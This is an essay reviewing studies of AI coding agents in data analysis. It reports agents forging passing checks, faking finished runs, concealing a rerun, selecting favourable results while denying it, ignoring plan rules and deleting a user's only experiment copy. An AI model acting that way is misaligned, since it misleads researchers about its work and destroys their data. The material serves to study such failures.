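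Long plans also mix important choices with routine ones. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 software practitioners for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*. The practitioners agreed that a specification should record what the software is for, but many also included details of how to build it. They found that agents behaved more reliably with specifications, but that planning and review took more effort. In a research plan, a reader likewise has to get through web addresses and package names to reach the few lines that define the treatment.

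Experiments suggest that people miss errors even in short plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people use an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a payment. About half could edit the agent's plan before it ran. Three of the six plans were flawed, but most people trusted both the flawed plans and the good ones. On a score of how well trust matched plan quality, where higher is better, the groups scored 0.03 to 0.27 for the flawed plans and 0.75 to 0.97 for the good ones.

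The worst plan put two actions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it missed a transaction. Nobody succeeded at this task when the plan ran unchanged, and between 10% and 13% of the people who could edit it succeeded. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, so the low success rate wasn't simply due to unwillingness to make changes. One participant explained, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". He et al. think the plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required.

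*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a design error. In mid-2025, the researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o. No plan had more than six steps, and three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, so comparing the two would not reveal the error. In the raw results, people judged the work less accurately when the plan was flawed. In separate sessions, 12 people thought aloud as they worked. Five started with the draft, four started with the plan, and three used the plan only for reference.

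The experiment also tested ways to make people question a plan. One group had to pick a step and identify an assumption behind it. In the think-aloud sessions, this led one person to notice that the plan relied on information missing from the source material. The same kind of discovery would expose the mislabelled counties. In the main experiment, the group that looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback in the raw results, but its lead over the group with no prompt was not statistically significant.

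However, a second analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, ranks the groups in the reverse order. It also finds that accuracy was higher on the flawed tasks, whereas the raw results show it was lower. Accidentally coding correct answers as wrong in the model would produce this pattern, but the paper does not discuss the conflict. As it stands, the experiment cannot settle whether looking for assumptions helps.

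Both experiments used members of the public working on short, everyday tasks. An expert reading a plan in their own field would know more, but would also have more to read. Researchers can reduce the reading by writing the important part themselves. A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* finds code much easier to review when it started from their own specification. For the mail-ballot study, a researcher could write half a page defining turnout, the treatment and the comparison group, and leave the agent to add the file names and software packages.

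## When the code or the written conclusion departs from the document

Even when the design document is right, a study can still go wrong when the agent turns the document into code or when it turns the code's output into sentences. Measuring how well agents do this requires a study with a known answer, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which agents redo published work.

### A clinical dataset with a known answer

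Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, ran such an experiment at University College London. Their data are clinical, but political scientists also use the method, survival analysis, for instance to study how long governments last. The original study followed 7,802 eyes through 12 years of injections for a disease that damages central vision. Its first author, Dun Jack Fu, is also an author of the experiment.

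Between February and July 2026, Wu and colleagues ran the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three versions of the task. In the first, it only proposed research questions. In the second, it received three outcomes to study, wrote its own plan and carried it out. In the third, it carried out a plan that the researchers had written from the original paper. They ran each version three times in each of three modes of Anthropic's software: Chat, which cannot run scripts by itself; Code, which writes and runs files on the user's computer; and Cowork, which has the most autonomy and may choose its own programming language. Of the 27 runs, 18 involved an analysis, and one of those produced nothing.

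Two numbers from the original analysis are the basis for comparison. Both concern the first outcome, which was the time until an eye's vision reached at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The hazard ratio for starting vision was 1.434 per five letters, so at any given moment an eye with a starting score five letters higher was about 43% more likely to reach the goal. The concordance was 0.749, so the model correctly predicted which eye would reach the goal sooner in about 75% of comparable pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

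All nine of the agent's plans named suitable statistical methods, and the simplest results were almost perfect. The median time to 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run. The errors were in the more complicated parts of the code.

The two agent plans that Wu and colleagues rated best led to the worst output. One, from a Chat run, specified entering starting vision into the model in five-letter steps and leaving out the number of injections. The code instead sorted vision into categories, and it crashed. After a correction and a second run, the concordance was 0.700. The other plan, from a Cowork run, was the most detailed of the nine and also left out injections. The code included them, and the hazard ratio fell to 1.329. The least specific plan, also from Cowork, led to the right set of eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.427. Nine plans are too few to tell whether detail makes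 code worse, but these two cases show that approving a good plan doesn't ensure that the code will follow it.

### A variable that should have stayed out

The researchers' own plan also excluded the number of injections and gave the reason. This number grows for as long as treatment continues, so it partly reflects how the eye has done since the start. Holding it constant can remove part of the effect the model should estimate.

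The same plan asked for a data layout that splits each eye's follow-up into intervals, so that a variable can change from one interval to the next. According to Wu and colleagues, all eight completed runs used this layout and then added the number of injections to the model. The hazard ratio stayed close to 1.434 in four runs and fell to between 1.219 and 1.264 in the other four. A hazard ratio of 1 means no effect, so in the run with the largest drop, the advantage of starting five letters better fell from 43% to 22%, or by about half. Wu and colleagues describe this drop as a bias of 15%, which understates it.

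This is a clear implementation error, since the code did the opposite of an explicit instruction. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that language models reproduce what a plan contains more reliably than what it deliberately leaves out. Their account is also inconsistent, because a note to the results table calls the number of injections a required variable, while the text says that the plan excluded it.

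### The same 184 eyes

When the agent worked from its own plans, all six Chat and Code runs analysed 5,794 eyes for the first outcome, 184 fewer than the original 5,978. The results table shows the same loss in one Cowork run. Wu and colleagues trace it to a strict inequality. For example, if a study admits people aged 18 or over but the code selects only ages greater than 18, everyone who is exactly 18 is excluded. Every Chat and Code run made the same mistake, so comparing those runs with one another would not have exposed it.

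The researchers' plan stated the eligibility rules, and seven of the eight completed runs using that plan had the right number of eyes. (According to the text, all eight did, but the table lists 5,809 for one of them.) So the loss began with a gap in the agent's plan, which the code filled incorrectly. It falls somewhere between a design error and an implementation error.

The missing eyes made almost no difference to the main estimate. Five of the six Chat and Code runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter, which compounds to about 1.436 over five letters (1.075⁵), almost the same as the original figure. The same mistake could matter in a study where the cases on the boundary differ from the rest, and readers couldn't tell from the estimate alone whether it had.

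### A fit statistic that improved by mistake

In one run with the researchers' plan, Cowork wrote its code in Python instead of R and split the follow-up into 83,088 intervals, compared with 35,949 in the original analysis. The concordance rose from 0.749 to 0.867, which makes the model look much better.

Extra intervals can distort the concordance. Suppose a program replaces one row covering a year of an eye's follow-up with twelve monthly rows, which add no new information. If the software treats each row as a separate eye, it makes many more comparisons, most of them with months in which nothing happened, and the concordance no longer measures how well the model ranks eyes. A researcher who sees a higher figure has little reason to look for a fault, and Wu and colleagues say that nobody could have detected this one from the model's output alone. Someone who knew roughly how many rows to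 expect would have noticed it from the row count.

An analysis can match the original script and still be wrong. Wu and colleagues later found that several variables violated the original model's assumption that hazard ratios stay constant over time. The original code also did not account for multiple results from the same patient. In the initial runs, the agent tested none of the model's assumptions. When the researchers told it to test them, it did in 17 of 18 runs.

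The experiment tested one agent on one dataset that people had already cleaned, with only three runs of each kind. Its counts show what can happen, but they do not give an error rate for agents in general, especially newer models. Memorisation probably did not distort the counts much, since the model's own analyses returned 5,794 eyes even though it could recall the published figure of 5,978 when asked directly.

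### When the text is vague and when the agent errs

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, ran a much larger test on social science, using 48 papers from leading economics and political science journals. The Institute for Replication had already classed all 48 as fully reproducible, so a failure could not simply mean that the published numbers were wrong.

A language model first extracted a description of each paper's methods, without any results. An agent then received this description, the data and empty versions of the paper's tables, and had to write code to fill in the tables. It had no access to the paper, the original code or the results, so the description served as its design document. Finally, a program compared each number with the published one. Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and agent software, using GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3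 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open model GLM-5.

The best combination was GPT-5.4 in an open-source program called OpenCode. Of the coefficients it produced, 91% had the right sign, whereas guessing "positive" every time would have scored 68%. More than 80% differed from the original coefficients by less than 1.96 of the original standard errors. These figures exclude the roughly one in seven coefficients that it left blank. No combination earned the top grade, which requires at least half of a table's numbers to be within 2% of the original, on more than about a quarter of the tables.

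The looser standard would pass some serious errors. In the vote-by-mail study, the agent's main estimate for the Democratic share was only 1.5 standard errors from the one Straus got with the corrected definition, so it would have counted as a success.

Kohler and colleagues had another agent compare the original code with the new code and trace each discrepancy to its cause. The most common cause was that the original paper's text omitted or contradicted something the original code did. One paper did not state which number stood for Democrats in the data. Claude Code assumed 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200. Both agents filled in the table, and only the comparison with the published results exposed the wrong guess.

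Mistakes by the agents were the second most common cause of failure. In one case, the table distinguished two versions of an experiment, and GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex program put each version's data in the other's column. The description already identified which was which, so clearer text would not have helped. The remaining failures came mostly from missing data and from omissions by the model that extracted the methods in the first step.

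It is hard to tell whether a discrepancy comes from vague text or from an agent's error, so the counts of each are uncertain. People who checked a sample agreed that 49 of 53 discrepancies were real, but they confirmed the stated cause for only 33 of the 49. They judged the stated cause wrong for six and were unsure about the other ten. An example from Kohler and colleagues suggests why. Claude Code and GLM-5 worked from the same description and made much the same change for the same table, replacing a specialised method for separating direct from indirect effects with a simple difference. The judging agent blamed Claude Code in the first case and the paper in the second.

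The stronger agents had fewer failures of either kind, even though all the agents worked from the same vague text. Kohler and colleagues conclude that the stronger agents resolved the ambiguities correctly more often. The best one also made more than twice as many tool calls as the others, many of them to read files. A capable agent is therefore useful when the document has gaps, but it also hides them. Someone can check the agent's guess against the original code for a published paper, but a new study has no such code, so the researcher may never learn that the agent had to guess.

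### How precise the document has to be

The details that matter are often small. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 study of immigration and support for social policy. With the original code, both matched every coefficient. With only a description of the methods, they matched the effect size, test statistic and significance level together in about 1% of cases or fewer, though they matched the direction and significance in at least two-thirds.

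Alizadeh and colleagues found four choices that the paper and its supplement never mention. One was how to treat an income of 999,996, which in the 1996 survey means the person gave no answer. An agent that reads this as an amount of money counts everyone who declined to answer among the richest people in the sample. The other three were whether to classify people outside the labour force as self-employed, how to group education levels, and which country to use as the baseline. The number of respondents in an analysis varied by up to about 1,000 depending on how an agent handled these choices.

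The table lists other details that an incomplete plan or paper left to the agent.

| Detail left open | What the agent did | Entry that would settle it | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a case exactly on a threshold counts | Lost the same 184 eyes in seven runs | "At least 1,000 voters", if the threshold is 1,000 | Wu and colleagues |
| Whether an optional variable enters the model | Wrote that injections "may be used", then left them out, which happened to be right | A list of the variables that go in and those that stay out | Wu and colleagues |
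| The unit of an effect | Reported the effect of one letter, where the convention is five | "Per five letters" | Wu and colleagues |
| What the answer codes mean | Took A1 and A2 as support for Democrats, when the right codes were A4 and A5 | The codes, copied from the survey's codebook | Kohler and colleagues |
| Which version of a test statistic to report | Used the one its software supplied | The name of the statistic and the command that computes it | Kohler and colleagues |

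In each of these cases, two competent people could read the text differently and both get plausible numbers. A design document needs to be precise at those points. It can be brief where a wrong choice would stop the program or produce an absurd result.

Nobody can foresee all such points. A researcher learns what 999,996 means only by opening the data or the codebook, and by then the agent may already have processed the file. The document can therefore require the agent to list each choice it makes about the data and the number of cases affected.

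A precise document leaves fewer gaps, but the AI may still not follow it. The rule about injections was clear, and the AI broke it in every completed run. Wu and colleagues therefore advise checking the model formula in the code itself. A person can do this quickly when the document lists the variables, because the formula is usually a single line.

### From the results to the sentences

Agents copy numbers well. In nearly all the runs by Wu and colleagues, the figures in the text matched the analysis log. A clinician compared the 17 narrative summaries with the original paper and found eight satisfactory in every respect, seven with minor issues, and two with serious faults.

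The code in the run with too many intervals also contained a serious error. It reversed the direction of an effect, so eyes with better starting vision seemed to keep good vision for less time. The summary reported that better vision was "paradoxically associated" with a shorter duration and confidently interpreted the finding. The word "paradoxically" suggests that the model detected that the result was odd, yet it explained the result instead of checking the code. The summary reported the computed result accurately, so comparing the text with the log would not have revealed the error, but a doctor who knew the disease would have become suspicious at once.

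The other faulty summary claimed that one drug was better than another at restoring vision, although the original study found no such difference. Wu and colleagues think the agent either invented the statistical significance or read too much into the result, but they do not establish which.

A third problem was that, after the crash described earlier, the agent corrected its script, reran it and reported the new results without mentioning the correction or the rerun. A reader who checked the summary against the original script would have been reading code that did not produce the reported numbers.

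### How a verdict can move when the estimates do not

Studies often produce many estimates of the same effect. Whether those estimates together support the hypothesis depends on the rule used to judge them, even if nobody writes that rule down. Suppose a study tests whether immigration reduces support for six kinds of social policy. Five of the six estimates are negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and two of those are statistically significant. The hypothesis fails if at least four estimates must be negative and significant. It is supported if most must be negative, or if at least one must be negative and significant.

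The rules differ enormously in how easily chance can satisfy them. If immigration has no effect, each estimate has a probability of 1/2 of being negative and, at the usual 5% level, a probability of 0.025 of being negative and significant. For six independent estimates:

at least four negative: (15 + 6 + 1) / 64 = 0.34

at least one negative and significant: 1 − 0.975⁶ = 0.14

at least four negative and significant: about 15 × 0.025⁴ = 0.000006

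The strictest rule has a drawback too, since it would miss many real effects. No rule is right for every study, but a researcher who picks one after seeing the estimates can often choose which conclusion the study reaches.

Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether an agent would do this. They used a question that 73 research teams had already studied with identical data, whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code and Codex, with the same models as before, each completed 20 runs, from plan to written conclusion. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 2 runs and Codex did so in 3. Few of the human teams had done so either (8 of 72).

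They then changed the prompt to instruct the agent to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". Claude Code declared support in 18 of 20 runs (90%), up from 10%. Codex went only from 3 runs to 5.

Claude Code's estimates changed much less than its verdicts. The average share of estimates in a run that were negative and significant rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Alizadeh and colleagues call the distribution essentially unchanged, which is a little strong because 20 runs are too few to rule out a modest shift. Claude Code also used clustered standard errors, which account for similarities among people in the same country, less often. Dropping them usually makes results look more certain, so this may explain part of the rise. Even after the rise, about three-quarters of the estimates did not support the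 hypothesis, yet Claude Code nearly always concluded that it was supported.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule for the verdict, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant, compared with 8 of 20 under the new prompt. Of the 12 runs without a rule under the new prompt, at least 10 ended with a verdict of support.

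Their own numbers show that this is only part of the explanation. Eighteen runs declared support and only 12 had no rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must also have declared support. The explanation also fits Codex poorly, because none of its plans under the neutral prompt contained a rule, yet it seldom declared support under either prompt. A better clue may be how often the conclusion quoted a rule from the plan. Claude Code did this in 10 of its 20 conclusions under the neutral prompt, but in only 2 under the new one. Even when the plan had a rule, the agent seems to have stopped using it when writing the conclusion.

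In three runs, Claude Code openly loosened the standard. In one, it declared support for the hypothesis because 16 of 18 main estimates pointed in the predicted direction. If the 18 were independent, chance would produce such a lopsided count less than once in a thousand tries. But they all came from the same surveys and countries, and a few unusual countries could push most of them in the same direction, so the count is much weaker evidence than it looks. In another run, the agent's plan called for a test on a combined index of all the policies. That test was not significant, so the agent relied on a looser count instead. A reader could find this clear departure from the design document by comparing the plan with the conclusion.

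The instruction was blunt, and Claude Code arguably followed it. A milder prompt had much less effect. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents that they were researchers who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, Claude Code's verdicts of support rose from 2 to 5 and Codex's from 3 to 4, but chance could explain these changes. It is also unclear what the blunt prompt contained, because the methods section describes it as an instruction to audit the earlier study's null result, which differs from the wording quoted with the results.

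People also draw conclusions that their estimates do not fully determine. Among the 73 human teams, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions. No one has given human researchers the same blunt instruction, so we don't know whether they would resist it better than Claude Code did.

### Choosing which result to report

Alizadeh and colleagues measured all the estimates that each run computed. An agent can leave those estimates unchanged and still mislead by presenting the most favourable one. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, examined the result the agent chose to report. They gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". An analysis fixed in advance would be significant 5% of the time. The four agents they tested reported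 a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%.

Repeated testing alone can produce rates like these. The probability that at least one of k independent tests is significant by chance is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 54% for 15 tests and 88% for 41. The agents may have run a different number of tests, since theirs probably overlapped, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how much searching the reported p-values don't account for.

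A p-value can be misleading even when the code is correct and the chosen analysis is described accurately. Gunsilius and colleagues give the example of an agent that compares the effects of a minimum-wage increase on teenagers and adults. If the agent reports the effect on teenagers because it looks larger, it has used the same data to choose the question and to answer it, even if it did not intend to deceive.

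To measure this, they reset an agent and run it again on subsamples of the data. They then compare how often it chooses its original analysis when the result looks favourable with how often it chooses that analysis overall. If the ratio is 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 should be treated as about 0.06, because the agent is twice as likely to report the analysis when the result looks favourable. On data from the same immigration debate, GPT-6-Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant, although it had explicitly tried to restrain its own search. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time, while GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when the result looked favourable.

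An agent's own account of how it chose is weak evidence. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents sometimes selected strongly while claiming not to. Some also adjusted their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because they had decided which tests to count after looking at the data.

Gunsilius and colleagues note that specifying the whole analysis before the agent sees the data would prevent this kind of selection, but would give up the flexibility that makes agents attractive. A researcher can keep some of that flexibility by specifying in advance only which result is the main one and the rule for drawing a conclusion from it, and letting the agent run other analyses labeled "exploratory". For the mail-ballot study, the design document would need only one sentence: "We will conclude that mail ballots raised turnout if the estimate from the main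 regression is positive and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero."

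## Why errors survive long runs

A run of several hours can contain hundreds of steps. The simplest way to estimate the risk of an error is to suppose that each step is right with probability p, that errors are independent of one another, and that the agent never repairs any. The probability that all n steps are right is then pⁿ. For an agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right, a run of 100 steps is free of errors with this probability:

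0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

Over 500 steps the figure falls below 1%. With 999 right steps in 1,000, it is 90% for 100 steps and 61% for 500.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, treats this model as a useful baseline that the evidence does not confirm. Agents repair some errors, especially those that produce an error message. Errors also cluster, because a step that follows a mistake often builds on it.

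### Errors that come in clusters

Suppose the chance of an error is 5% after a correct step and 60% after a wrong one. Let w be the share of steps that are wrong in the long run. A wrong step follows either a correct step or another wrong one, so

w = 0.05 × (1 − w) + 0.60 × w

which gives w = 0.05 / 0.45, or about 11%. A cluster of errors lasts 2.5 steps on average, since the chance of leaving it at each step is 40%.

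With clustering, 34% of twenty-step stretches contain no errors (0.889 × 0.95¹⁹), compared with only 9% if errors occurred independently at the same 11% rate per step (0.889²⁰). The errors are concentrated in the other stretches, so an agent's average error rate is a poor guide to any single run.

This model also has a gap, because it treats the agent as recovered once the agent stops making new mistakes, even though the old mistake may still be in the data. If an agent accidentally drops 200 counties from a table and then writes ten correct lines of code, all ten lines use the incomplete table.

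### After the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do after making a mistake. They collected 2,518 runs from several families of models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini. The tasks were repairing real software, operating a computer through typed commands, and analysing biological data. Two people read each run and marked the first step that was wrong given the information available at that point. For the software and typed-command runs, the researchers also had a label for every step.

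In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%, close to those in the invented example. Under the formula above, these rates mean that about 5% of steps in software engineering and 11% in computer use are wrong in the long run.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that a wrong step makes the next one 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong. Comparing error rates after wrong and correct steps can't establish this by itself, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose 95% of steps are in easy runs, where 2% of steps are wrong, and 5% are in hard runs, where half are wrong, with independent errors inside each run. Across all runs, the error rate would be about 3% after a correct step and 29% after a wrong one, a ratio of nine, even though no error caused another. A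 second analysis gives better evidence that errors cause later ones. AI judges classified each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one, and the share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

After its first mistake, an agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, it never acknowledged the mistake, and in 72.6% it carried on regardless, for example by making new mistakes or declaring the task done. Rahman and colleagues use the term "failure signature" for the combination of failing to recover, not acknowledging the mistake and carrying on regardless, but all three occurred together in only 13.7% of runs, less than the 19% expected if they were unrelated. The researchers describe the findings on recovery and detection as directional because the samples are smaller. The analysis also leaves out about 43% of failed runs, in which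 no single mistake was decisive and the failure built up gradually.

Recovery rates differed widely between settings. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because they could use tests to find the fault and confirm the repair. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake, yet solved the task only 19% of the time. They accounted for nearly three-quarters of all runs, so the overall recovery rate of 30.5% mostly reflects their results. Agents that analysed biological data tended to miss their mistakes and leave them unrepaired. Quantitative social science is probably most like this last setting, since many of its errors don't cause a test to fail.

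Rahman and colleagues call a failure silent when the failed run's last step is labeled "correct". By this definition, 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs were silent. Most steps in most runs are correct, so even a failed run will usually end on a correct step, which makes the figure less alarming. The definition is also narrower than the idea of a silent error in a study, because it considers only the last step.

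In some runs that passed their final check, the agent had done harm along the way. In one, it ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room. In others, it faked success by writing a placeholder solution, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. Faking was most common in open-ended, science-like tasks with no automatic check to expose it. Unsafe actions were rare (65 across all runs), but three-quarters were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged the risk in only 3%.

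### Whether another model can find the mistake

A researcher who can't read hundreds of steps might ask a second model to do it. Rahman and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the complete record of each run and asked them to find the first mistake. They also measured how well each model separated failed runs from correct ones, using the F1 score, which combines the share of failed runs the model catches with the share of flagged runs that had actually failed. The maximum score is 100.

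The last row of the table shows the score a judge would get by calling every run a failure without reading any of them. It is calculated from the number of failed and correct runs in the test.

| | Software | Computer use | Biological data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge, first mistake found in failed runs | 26.8% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Best judge, F1 score for spotting failed runs | 69.9 | 88.2 | 80.0 |
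| Calling every run a failure, F1 score | 67.5 | 85.7 | 54.3 |

Rahman and colleagues write that detecting a failed run is much easier than locating the mistake. The table supports this for the biological runs, which averaged ten steps. But for the longer software and computer-use runs, the best judges scored only two or three points above a judge that marks every run as failed.

The judges also made opposite errors. On the software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but about two in five of its alarms were false. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 32%, so if it reported no failures in a run, that would have been weak evidence that the run was sound.

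Finding the exact step is a strict test, and the two human readers sometimes chose different steps. When Rahman and colleagues accepted any answer within three steps of the true one, the best judges succeeded in about half of the software and computer-use runs, which could still save a person a lot of reading.

Training also seems to improve this skill. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on their labels and had it choose among several attempts at each task. Compared with a single attempt, this raised the share of solved tasks from 81.8% to 90.2% in computer use, but only from 50.1% to 53.2% in biological data analysis, which was not in Scout's training data.

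### How one wrong result spreads through an analysis

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested data analysis directly, using 68 tasks built from public notebooks on Kaggle, a data-science competition website. Each task is a series of about 33 requests, called turns, and the agent's data and code stay in memory from one turn to the next. A request may start a new piece of analysis, change a definition for later turns, try another assumption once, or return to an earlier version. The average turn depends directly on about three earlier ones.

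Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 48.45% of its answers correct. GPT-5.4 reached 43.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 41.6%. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points from the first tenth of a task to the last.

These scores partly count the same mistake many times. Suppose an agent handles 95% of requests correctly when its inputs are right, and it works through 33 requests that each use the previous answer. If no error is repaired, the simple compounding model gives a 0.95ᵏ chance of a correct answer at turn k, which averages 47% over the 33 turns. The real tasks are not single chains, and the agents made many other errors, but a score near 50% on such a benchmark doesn't mean that half of the individual steps were wrong.

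Some of the fall in accuracy may also come from harder requests rather than from the length of the session. The models answered 44.4% of requests for new analysis correctly, but only 22.2% of requests to return to an earlier version. A shift from easy to hard types of request could therefore explain at most about 22 of the 47 points. Accuracy was also lower on turns that depended on more of the earlier turns, so the rest of the fall may come partly from more complicated questions and partly from session length itself.

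Xu and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex agent sort 3,207 wrong answers by cause. Between 52% and 69% of each model's errors were specific to long sessions. The most common of these were cascade errors, in which the current step is right but uses an earlier wrong result. The next most common were errors in which the agent chose, updated or restored the wrong version of the analysis. Simple forgetting was less common. People labelled 200 of the cases without seeing Codex's labels and agreed with Codex on 81.5% of them.

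A request to return to an earlier version, which Xu and colleagues call a rollback, shows how such an error stays hidden. In one of their examples, "high-activity users" of a service first means people with at least 10 sessions and later means people with at least 20. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of the 400 people with 10 to 19 sessions came back the next month, as did 90 of the 100 people with 20 or more.

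1. Under the first definition, the return rate is (200 + 90) / 500 = 58%.
2. The user raises the cut-off to 20. The agent deletes everyone below it from the table and correctly reports 90 / 100 = 90%.
3. Ten turns later, the user asks for the return rate under the first definition again. The agent selects everyone with at least 10 sessions from the table in memory, which now holds only 100 people, and reports 90%.

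The code in the third step is correct and produces no warning. The agent would have found the right answer, 58%, by reloading the original data. The same thing can happen in a study of elections when an agent drops 2020 for a robustness check and then continues the main analysis without restoring it. Reporting the number of observations beside every estimate would expose the loss, if someone compared the counts.

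As a possible remedy, Xu and colleagues cleared GPT-5.4's memory of data and code once per task, leaving the conversation intact. Tasks that had been going badly improved slightly, while tasks that had been going well became much worse. They read this as a trade-off between removing errors and losing useful work. However, they sorted the tasks by accuracy on the same turns they used for the comparison. Some tasks score badly through bad luck and would tend to improve on any second attempt, just as lucky ones would tend to decline. Without a second run in which the agent kept its memory, the experiment can't separate the effect of the reset from chance.

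The agents also took fewer steps per request as a session went on, with an average decline of 4.3. That may be harmless, since later requests can reuse existing tables. Xu and colleagues suspect it also means less checking, which would let early errors last longer.

### What gets lost when the record is shortened

When an agent's software repeatedly replaces old text with summaries to save space, the losses add up. Suppose an agent makes 50 decisions early in a run, and each decision has a 98% chance of surviving each summary. After ten rounds, about 82% of them (0.98¹⁰) remain, so about nine have disappeared. The summary doesn't show that anything is missing, and the model continues as if those decisions had never been made.

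Summaries are unlikely to lose instructions at random. *Governance Decay*, by Chen and colleagues, describes how summaries can erase safety rules that an agent received at the start. A summary keeps what seems useful for the current task, so it can drop a rule that hasn't come up yet. Research instructions can be lost in the same way. In a study of mail ballots, for example, the instruction to leave out special elections doesn't matter for the first six hours if the first special election appears in the seventh. By then the instruction may be gone, and the agent would add the election to the data.

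*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts at autonomous machine-learning research using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, in which agents lost track of earlier decisions and ran comparison models with settings that differed from the plan. When writing the paper, the agent did not consult the early project files, and the draft read like a list of experiments with no reason behind them. In response, the researchers had the agent record its decisions at the end of each session.

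An agent can also drift from instructions it still has. In the same project, a complicated planning method kept running out of time during training. Each time, the agent simplified the method to solve the immediate problem, until only a standard method was left, which was no longer the idea under test. In another attempt, the agent tested its hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below published results, which made the comparison scientifically meaningless. Three of the four attempts failed. The one that succeeded involved only data analysis, with no models to train, and its errors were easier to repair.

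This evidence comes from a few runs with models from 2025, and nobody counted how often each problem occurred, but it suggests what to look for in a social-science run. If a planned method fails to converge and the agent replaces it with a simpler one, the agent may describe the simpler method accurately in the final report without mentioning that the question has changed.

### Length alone does not predict failure

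Several results don't fit the idea that errors simply accumulate, with failure rising steadily as a run gets longer. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents recovered from a first mistake almost four times as often as computer-use agents, although their runs were only slightly shorter, averaging 28 steps rather than 33. The feedback available to the agent mattered far more than the five extra steps.

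Chen and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over a very long period. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into what the survey calls a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear link to when the context window filled up, so a larger window might not have prevented them.

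The two-state example cannot produce a meltdown, because its clusters of errors end after 2.5 steps on average. A better model would need a third state that an agent seldom enters and almost never leaves. Chen and colleagues find no theory that predicts when a meltdown will happen, so ten good runs are limited evidence about the eleventh, and a short run isn't necessarily safe.

### How long a task current models can finish

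LongDS-Bench used models from the first half of 2026, and newer ones have since overtaken them. The best-known measure of this progress is the time horizon, which METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, updated in January. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks and then gives the tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. Mollick's agent spent nine and a half hours on Concord, but that is machine time and cannot be compared directly with a time horizon.

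METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the task set behind this measure as nearly saturated. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR later put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

Success half the time is also far below what research needs. If failures struck at a constant rate, as in the simple compounding model, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply the following:

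length of task completed 90% of the time = 16 × ln 0.9 / ln 0.5 = 2.4 hours

For 99% success, the task length would be about 14 minutes. Real success rates won't follow this curve exactly, but the task length an AI can handle reliably will still be shorter than the length it can handle half the time.

The hours are less precise than they look. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling rate of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 16 hours into 7 or 37. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes of human time is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes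 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An early jump in the horizon is therefore a poor guide to how hard the next jump of the same proportion will be.

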